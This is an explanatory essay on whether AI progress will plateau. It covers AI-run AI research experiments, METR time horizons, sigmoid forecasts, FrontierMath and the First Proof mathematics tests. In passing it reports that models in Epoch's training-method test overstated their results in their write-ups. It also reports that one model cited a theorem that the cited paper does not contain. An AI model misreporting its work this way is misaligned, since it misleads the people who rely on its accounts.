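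Physicists have also proposed a laboratory experiment in which two tiny masses are each in a quantum superposition of two positions and interact only through gravity. If quantum theory applies to gravity, the masses should become entangled, so measurements on them would be correlated in a way classical physics cannot explain. If experimenters saw no entanglement under the right conditions, that would be evidence against most theories of quantum gravity. Seeing it would support the idea that gravity is quantum but would not show which theory is right.

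If experiments confirmed the new theory, it could be a strong counterexample to Zahavy's claim that language models cannot jump to new axioms, provided that GPT-6 Astra, rather than the people working with it, supplied the central assumptions. For now, the theory shows that AI can help produce a serious candidate, which is much easier than producing a correct theory.

### Testing AI on AI research

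In AI research, a program can measure whether a change makes training faster, but choosing a worthwhile question or interpreting a confusing result takes judgement. The field is therefore a good place to compare AI's abilities with and without a reliable check.

AI does very well on tasks that a program can score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. They also find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, which suggests that at least some ability carries over to them.

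Models are still weaker on research tasks where answers are slow or hard to check. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that improve from a low level could eventually overtake people, or they could stall before then.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method and compared their results with those of a recent human method. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its improvement, respectively. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human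 method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

The checking version does not fully explain this failure, because Epoch could measure how well each new method worked. Each measurement required the model to train another model, which takes far more compute than checking a step in Lean. The models could therefore try relatively few ideas and needed good judgement about which to try. Their failure could reflect poor judgement, a lack of good ideas, or both.

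### Research with no score

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on more open-ended questions. They gave an AI agent the main research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so it could not look up the answers. They then asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the agent's work as a conference submission. These graders had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more depth than an ordinary referee.

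The method avoids another weakness of ordinary peer review, which is that a company can cheaply generate many papers, submit them all and announce only the ones that conferences accept.

One of the questions was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had:

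- five days, later extended to six
- $3,000 to spend on using the model
- further credits for running experiments
- full control of a computer with access to the web

The agents did essentially all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. Yet the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

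The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small experiments that could not have shown whether they would work. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other case, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

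The agents had criticism to work with throughout. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended accepting either paper. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they needed to rethink their experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

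Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, developers could use AI reviews as training rewards for research that has no natural verifier. But the researchers point out that this evidence cannot establish how accurate the reviews are. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. A second test with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, repeated nearly all the failures on one of the questions, so the choice of model or software probably doesn't explain them, though stronger models have appeared since.

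Epoch AI tested models on some work of this kind in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November. It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

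On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Kirgis and colleagues had found much the same weaknesses in older models. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for the proposal to train models on AI reviews, because a model that rewards its own mistakes will reinforce them.

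In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) finds a similar gap between benchmarks and ordinary research. Naam looks at the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. The length implied by benchmark scores is 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Tasks inside a company are messier, which could account for much of the gap, but Naam's ratios also depend on the method for converting benchmark scores into task lengths.

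### How much research AI already does

The companies' own figures show AI taking over a large part of AI research, while people still do much of the work of choosing its direction. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

That is a remarkable increase in six months, but the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models and depends heavily on what counts as leading. The Decoder reports that Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. That is hard to reconcile with Claude leading only about a quarter of the work in August, so the two figures must use very different definitions.

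OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

In November OpenAI published more detailed figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. Engineers can test whether such code works and how fast it runs, so a lack of checks is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures. Like Epoch's training-method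 test, this suggests that whether AI can do a task does not depend only on whether people can check the result.

### Could AI remove its own ceiling?

If AI does have a ceiling, its ability to do AI research affects how long the ceiling will last. One argument is that AI could never remove it:

1. AI cannot solve problems that require more than a certain amount of ingenuity.
2. Removing this limit is one of those problems.
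3. So AI cannot remove the limit.

On this reasoning, AI would lack the ingenuity because nobody had removed the ceiling, and it could not remove the ceiling because it lacked the ingenuity. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise needs its own evidence, because improving a system can be quite different in difficulty from solving the problems that the improved system will solve. For example, the engineers who built AlphaGo Zero could not have beaten it at Go.

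Many ordinary improvements might be enough. If 50 changes each made training 5% more efficient, and their effects multiplied, training would become about 11 times more efficient. AI is already strong at this sort of work because a program can measure the gains. Kirgis and colleagues mention experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as optimising small language models. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) argues that AI has automated a major part of AI research simply by becoming good at programming, which speeds up everyone involved.

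Whether ordinary improvements could remove a ceiling depends on what causes it. If models fail on hard problems because small mistakes accumulate, gradual gains in reliability would raise the ceiling. If they fail because their training cannot produce some kind of idea, making that training more efficient might only bring them to the same ceiling sooner. Anthropic says Claude can handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder. A sceptic can accept this and still argue that removing the ceiling would take a paradigm shift.

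But people could supply the paradigm shift. The argument concerns what AI can do alone, and human researchers will keep working on the problem with AI's help. Human insight would then be needed to remove the ceiling, but might not be needed afterwards.

There is some evidence that this help is substantial and growing. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. This was a pilot, and the task had a clear numerical score, so the gain might be smaller for research that depends on judgement.

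METR has also studied the effect on a whole company, Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

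Faster research so far does not guarantee that the feedback loop behind it will continue. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: better models provide more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and that effort produces better models. The second stage could weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Davidson thinks that a doubling of research speed without such a shortage rules out the strongest versions of this worry, but that a shortage could still appear later.

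Work that only people can do would limit the speed-up as well. If AI did a fraction a of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − a) times as fast. That is only about 1.35 times as fast if a is 26%, and 5 times if a is 80%. In the second case, research couldn't speed up further until AI took over some of the remaining 20%. Limits like this slow progress towards removing a ceiling but don't stop it.

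The circular argument would be much stronger if people had an ability they could use but not build into a machine. For example, people recognised faces for thousands of years before anyone could make a computer do it. Engineers eventually succeeded, without fully understanding how people do it, by training networks on huge numbers of photographs labelled with the right answers. Good judgement in research might be harder to teach this way, because for most research decisions nobody ever finds out the right answer.

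## What capability trends can show about a plateau

Nobody knows which of these possible causes, if any, will make AI plateau, so many forecasters extrapolate from past progress instead. A steady rise in capability shows that AI has not plateaued yet, but it gives very little evidence about how much further AI can improve.

### Two ceilings, one curve

Growth that meets a limit often follows a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. The most common kind is the logistic curve:

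y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling and growth starts to slow.

Long before t₀, the exponential term in the formula is much larger than 1, so y is very close to the ordinary exponential Ce^(kt), where C = Le^(−kt₀). The ceiling affects this exponential only through C, and a higher ceiling with a later inflection point can give the same C. The logistic curve falls below the exponential by the fraction y/L, the share of the ceiling it has already reached, so at 1% of its ceiling it is 1% below the exponential.

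Suppose the length of task AI can complete starts at one hour and at first doubles every four months. The table compares unlimited growth with two logistic curves, with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 hours.

| Months | No ceiling (hours) | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
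| 48 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 64 | 65,536 | 985 | 8,676 |

If each measurement could be off by 10% either way, nobody could reliably tell the three columns apart during the first two years. A year and a half later, the lower curve would already be past its inflection point.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that better measurements would not always help predict a plateau. In some families of sigmoids, growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, so even perfect early data would not reveal the ceiling. The paper also finds that forecasters who fit sigmoids to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the present, wherever it really is. One paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 infections would peak that October and total about 14 million worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, there had already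 been at least ten times as many cases.

### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used curve of AI progress is METR's graph of time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR estimates a model's horizon in four steps:

1. It collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
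2. It pays skilled people to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
3. It runs the AI model on each task several times.
4. It fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, the fitted curve is

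ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α and β are constants. This curve is logistic too, but it describes a single model's results and has no bearing on whether progress over time will level off. Suppose that a model has a horizon of eight hours and that halving a task's length doubles the odds of success. Its odds would then be 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1 on two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be two hours.

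Real results are less smooth. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*How to game the METR plot* notes that in March 2025 the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had added harder tasks between the two measurements, so a line joining them would be misleading. It would imply a doubling time of 4.2 months rather than the reported 3.6.

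METR had to add harder tasks because its old set was running out of tasks that could challenge the models. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. If it had kept using those tasks, the graph could have levelled off even while the models kept improving. Long tasks are also hard to calibrate. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

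These problems affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't change how quickly they double. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but this hasn't been tested.

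### What a doubling means

The time a task takes humans is only a stand-in for its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with each doubling of task length. Extending AI time horizons from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending them from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

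Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI ability has even steps, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. This makes it hard to show that AI is improving exponentially or that it is slowing down. A complete halt would be easier to recognise, because models' scores would stop rising on any scale that ranked problems correctly by difficulty. A near halt is harder to identify, because a long stretch of slow progress might only mean that the next problems are much harder than the last.

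The trend also covers a narrow range of work. METR (2026) finds that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. Naam finds that horizons inside companies are shorter and also grow more slowly. For September, Naam's extrapolation from benchmark scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. AI could thus stall on messy work while METR's graph kept rising.

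Time horizons are also a poor guide to the hardest problems AI can solve. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours, less than four working days. A horizon measures the length of tasks, from a fixed set, that a model completes half the time, whereas a proof needs only one success, perhaps after many failures and with far more computation. Extending METR's trend would not have predicted the date of that proof, and a break in the trend would not show that such proofs were about to stop.

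### The sigmoid forecast

METR reported in 2025 that its data showed no sign of levelling off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disagreed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

Part of the disagreement comes from how each side measured errors. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counted equally for a one-minute horizon and a two-hour one. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, so errors of a few minutes on early models hardly mattered and their curve depended mainly on the few most recent models.

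They also proposed a second model, which has a more interesting explanation behind it:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this model, "base" ability comes from larger models and more data, and "reasoning" ability comes from training models to reason at length before answering. Each follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted inflection point in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts are much the same as METR's until about July 2026, then level off.

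The simple curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling cannot have been much above four and a half hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its graph. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives that model's horizon, after a later correction, as about 12 hours. The task set had changed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the forecast first among sigmoids that people drew too early.

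The second model has also predicted poorly so far. It predicted that growth in horizons would be levelling off in November, but Kinniment and colleagues found them still doubling every few months then. However, this comparison uses only a few months of data, from yet another set of tasks.

Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a firm forecast of their own. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* supports their point about fragility. It fitted four growth curves to METR's data from before Opus 4.6, and all four fitted about equally well. Steady exponential growth would reach a one-month horizon in about September 2028, while one of the accelerating curves would reach it in November 2027. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached it.

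Their explanation of past growth could also still be right. Ge and colleagues prove that several sigmoids multiplied together can look roughly exponential while new ones keep starting to rise, and then level off after the last. Astral Codex Ten describes the airspeed record similarly. Propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they neared their limits, and the record then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because no country was willing to pay for anything faster. If AI progress works like this, forecasting it means predicting whether researchers will find another technique as productive as reasoning, and a graph of past horizons contains almost no information about that.

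### FrontierMath, a ceiling that moved

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, divided into four tiers. Most answers are large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported the results of having GPT-5 attempt the 290 problems in the first three tiers 32 times each.

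| Runs | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

Each doubling of the number of runs added fewer solved problems than the one before. Epoch's rough guess was that the share solved would never reach 50%. As a check, it had GPT-5 try ten randomly chosen unsolved problems another 100 times each, and every attempt failed. Across all the models Epoch had tested, AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once, and Epoch estimated that this share would stay below 70% even if all those models kept trying indefinitely.

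This was probably a ceiling for GPT-5 in practice, but it came from sampling the same model repeatedly, which doesn't change that model's chance of solving each problem. A better model does change those chances, sometimes enormously. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which a model gets right half the time. The model solves it about once in 1,024 attempts, so 32 runs would probably all fail, and the problem would appear to be above the model's ceiling. If its successor got each step right 90% of the time, it would solve the same problem in about 35% of attempts.

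Scores on Tier 4, the hardest level, show how quickly newer models can improve on older ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the tier has 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks, and Epoch uses 48 of them for testing. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier and solved its one remaining problem that no AI had solved before.

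Epoch AI had suggested interpreting such gains as greater reliability if a new model solves only problems that some earlier model had solved at least once, and as a new ability if it solves problems that every earlier model had failed. Its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that after GPT-5.2 Pro's run, all models together had solved only 17 of the 48 problems. Greater reliability on those 17 could have raised the score to at most 35%, so most of the later gain came from problems that no earlier model had solved.

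OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which might have helped its models. The earlier results show no sign of this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the problems that OpenAI had not seen and 25% of those it had, a difference that Epoch considers too small to be significant. One success was less impressive than it looked because the model had found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work.

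Epoch AI now considers Tier 4 of FrontierMath saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of it. A saturated test cannot distinguish a model that barely solves its hardest problem from one that could solve much harder ones. Every FrontierMath problem has an answer its author already knew, whereas an open problem might take experts far longer than a few weeks. Epoch's *AI in math* lists a separate benchmark, launched in January 2026, of problems that professional mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to solve. That benchmark is a better place to look for a ceiling, though low scores on it could mean that the problems are beyond people too.

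### The 2025 bear case

Some sceptics have written down their predictions, so they can be checked. In one of the best-known examples, *A Bear Case* (March 2025), Thane Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks.

In the essay, Ruthenis expected models to keep improving, but not in the directions that matter for AGI, and admitted to not being fully committed to this view. An AI-written abstract of the essay adds that language models will be useful tools throughout the economy by the 2030s without broadly replacing human labour, and that someone will probably find a different approach in that decade. It also says the models struggle to stay focused over long chains of reasoning.

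Ruthenis's main prediction is about the 2030s, so nobody can test it yet. The reasons behind it can be checked now, and the one about long reasoning has held up poorly, given the length of Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The models' poor choices in open-ended research fit the bear case better, since the models are weaker there in judgement than in technical work. Ruthenis could therefore be wrong about how far language models would go in mathematics but right that they won't replace researchers in general.

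*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. A company that raises that share from 1% to 50% can spend 50 times as much on reinforcement learning without increasing its total budget, but after that it can only double the amount before it needs a larger budget. In November horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet arrived. The forecast has another year to run, and if it fails, that would be evidence against the cause it proposes.

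Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

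### How much failed predictions prove

This record does not rule out an AI plateau. Astral Codex Ten adds examples from other fields, such as official forecasters who predicted year after year that the growth of solar power was about to level off. They wrongly assumed that the trend would bend at about the time they happened to be studying it.

Failed forecasts of a limit do not show that no limit exists. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, yet Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of wrong predictions that world production was about to peak. Predictions that AI is about to plateau could likewise keep failing even if AI does have a ceiling.

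The successes themselves are better evidence, because each one rules out a ceiling below that level. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a ceiling, equally likely to be at any of ten levels of difficulty, and AI then passes the first five. The chance that a ceiling exists falls from 50% to 33%, but the chance that it lies at the very next level rises from 5% to almost 7%. So a long run of progress can make a plateau less likely overall without making one at the next level less likely.

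For people who don't know what drives a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI began in 2019, the rule gives a median of seven more years. The rule is meant to discourage premature talk of a plateau, but its simplest version still gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years and a 42% chance that it ends within five, using the formula x/(7 + x) for x years. Both the starting date and the formula are somewhat arbitrary.

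### What the experts forecast

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts and superforecasters when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

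These distant dates are not forecasts of a plateau in research, because a single hard-to-automate occupation would delay the milestone even if AI had overtaken every mathematician decades earlier. The panel also had to assume that the milestone would arrive by 2100, so the medians leave out the possibility that AI stalls and never reaches it. Most of the famous results of 2026 came after the panel had answered.

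The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the other extreme. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

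They moved their forecasts forward mainly because of METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so the forecasts depend heavily on a report whose main evidence is redacted. But if the milestone they forecast is reached, it would be much stronger evidence against a plateau than another rise in METR's graph, because a company that preferred AI to the best human researchers would no longer need human insight to improve its models.

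## Experiments that could detect a plateau

Forecasts and trend lines cannot show where AI will stop improving. A controlled experiment could at least show which problems are too hard for it now, and repeating the experiment would show whether that boundary is moving. A fair test has four requirements:

- The solutions must not appear in the models' training data or anywhere the models can search.
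- People must rate the difficulty of the problems without knowing which ones AI can solve. Otherwise "hard" could come to mean "not yet solved by AI", and AI would seem stuck below the hard problems whatever it achieved.
- The organisers must report every attempt, including the failures.
- They must record how much people helped and how much the computation cost.

Announced successes rarely meet these requirements. Tao says much of the public evidence is subject to "severe reporting bias". This bias could hide a plateau. Suppose a company's models solve 1% of the problems they try. If the company tries 1,000 problems one year and 10,000 the next, the number of solutions it can announce will rise from about 10 to about 100, even though its models have not improved.

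Companies seldom reveal how many problems they tried, but OpenAI's October release is an exception. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that the release's 372 families of results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of roughly 9%. About half of the results were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. The success rate also doesn't show at what difficulty the successes stop, because there is no independent rating of how hard the 4,000 problems were.

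*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) comes closer to a fair test. It chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance, gave each model a $300 budget per problem, and accepted only formally verified solutions. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. With so few successes, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on such problems could be from about 0.4% to 10%. Nobody had solved these problems before, so a failure might mean only that the problem is beyond people as well.

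### First Proof

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids that difficulty by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In February 2026 the organisers posted ten questions from their own research, kept the answers encrypted for a short time, and gave anyone a week to try them. They did not formally grade the attempts or check whether people had helped the models. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI's admission that its staff "sometimes suggested retrying strategies that appeared fruitful in earlier attempts", which the rules did not allow.

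The organisers ran the tests for the second batch themselves, as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes. Contributors supplied problems with proofs of at most eight pages and recorded beforehand how difficult they thought each one was. Each AI system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had written them, with two or three referees for each. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, meaning corrections so routine that the referee would not need to check them. *Nature* called it the first test to combine research-level problems, no overlap with training data, and formal grading by mathematicians.

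One entrant was a single model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were "harnesses", programs that call a model many times and check its work.

| System | Problems passed | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | about $350 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | about $480 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | about $12 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | about $100 |

Together they passed seven of the ten problems. Technical faults affected two of the scores. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, and timeouts corrupted some of Momus's runs. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as "six or seven" because some answers were so close to the pass mark.

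The contributors' own estimates of difficulty make it possible to compare what is hard for people with what is hard for AI.

| Problem | Contributors' estimate | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability | Several days | 3 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for someone who knows the author's earlier paper, perhaps years otherwise | 3 |
| 3. Probability | Hard to judge; needs a link to another field | 1 |
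| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks at a third of the author's working time | 0 |
| 5. Random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 |
| 6. Lattices | Four to five months, including work on a wider conjecture | 2 |
| 7. Topology | A few hours | 4 |
| 8. Matroids | Within reach of an advanced graduate student | 0 |
| 9. Combinatorics | Short, given a trick from one author's PhD | 3 |
| 10. Operator algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 |

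How long a problem takes people was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Two systems gave essentially flawless answers to the lattice problem, which came out of months of work, while every system failed three problems that people would probably solve in weeks. 王 (2026) reports in *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* that the mathematician Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thinks the unsolved problems may have been further from the published literature rather than harder. Problem 2 fits her view, because all three successful systems adapted the proof in an earlier paper by the problem's author. If she is right, ordering problems by human effort could make a sharp ceiling look blurred.

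The answers also show why the grading needs specialists. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the result it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did, and all three referees called it essentially flawless.

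The second batch did not fully meet the requirement of independent difficulty. Before choosing the ten problems, the organisers had contributors test candidates on several public models, to screen out any whose solutions were standard or close to the literature. None of those models solved any of the final ten. This screening makes a single batch more demanding, but it could distort comparisons over time. If every new batch excluded whatever the latest models could solve quickly, scores might stay level while AI kept improving.

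Scores rose on the third batch, which First Proof (2026) published on 14 October. This batch allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and penalised wrong answers, so a system scored better by submitting nothing than by submitting a wrong proof. ProofCouncil, now running mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for a total of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system, if citations and style are set aside. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model whose parameters are public, solved none and cost about $2,000.

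*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the second and third batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. The organisers could compare systems across batches by also running the previous batch's systems on each new set of problems. Any difference in results would then come from the systems.

A bigger obstacle to detecting a plateau is that the best score is already close to the maximum. If there is a ceiling, it probably lies among problems with longer proofs, which take much more work to grade. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, a co-founder of the project, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as a main finding of the second batch. Williamson considers First Proof probably the most comprehensive picture of AI's ability in research mathematics, but thinks it has not run long enough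 to extrapolate from. The fourth batch is due in January 2027.

### Testing for new concepts

First Proof tests only whether AI can prove a given statement. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, but have no concrete proposal for measuring it. Testing the theory version of the plateau hypothesis requires such a measurement.

Researchers could train a model only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the training text at 1911 and testing whether the model arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained such models, called Ranke-4B, on text that ends at dates such as 1913, but they built them for historical research, not to test discovery.

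A success would be strong evidence against the theory version, provided that no later knowledge had leaked to the model. Leaks are easy to miss, since a scanned book from 1890 may include a modern introduction, and developers usually train models to reason using problems that people wrote recently. The question can also leak information. For example, asking a model whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing reveals Einstein's most important idea.

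A failure would be harder to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models train on, so a historical model may fail because it is weak in general. Researchers could check this by supplying Einstein's assumptions one at a time. If the model derived the theory from the full set but never without the equivalence principle, that would support Zahavy's claim that models can deduce but not jump. If it failed even when given every assumption, the experiment would not show whether it could form new concepts. Testing many smaller discoveries from the same period would also help, because almost no human would have found general relativity either.

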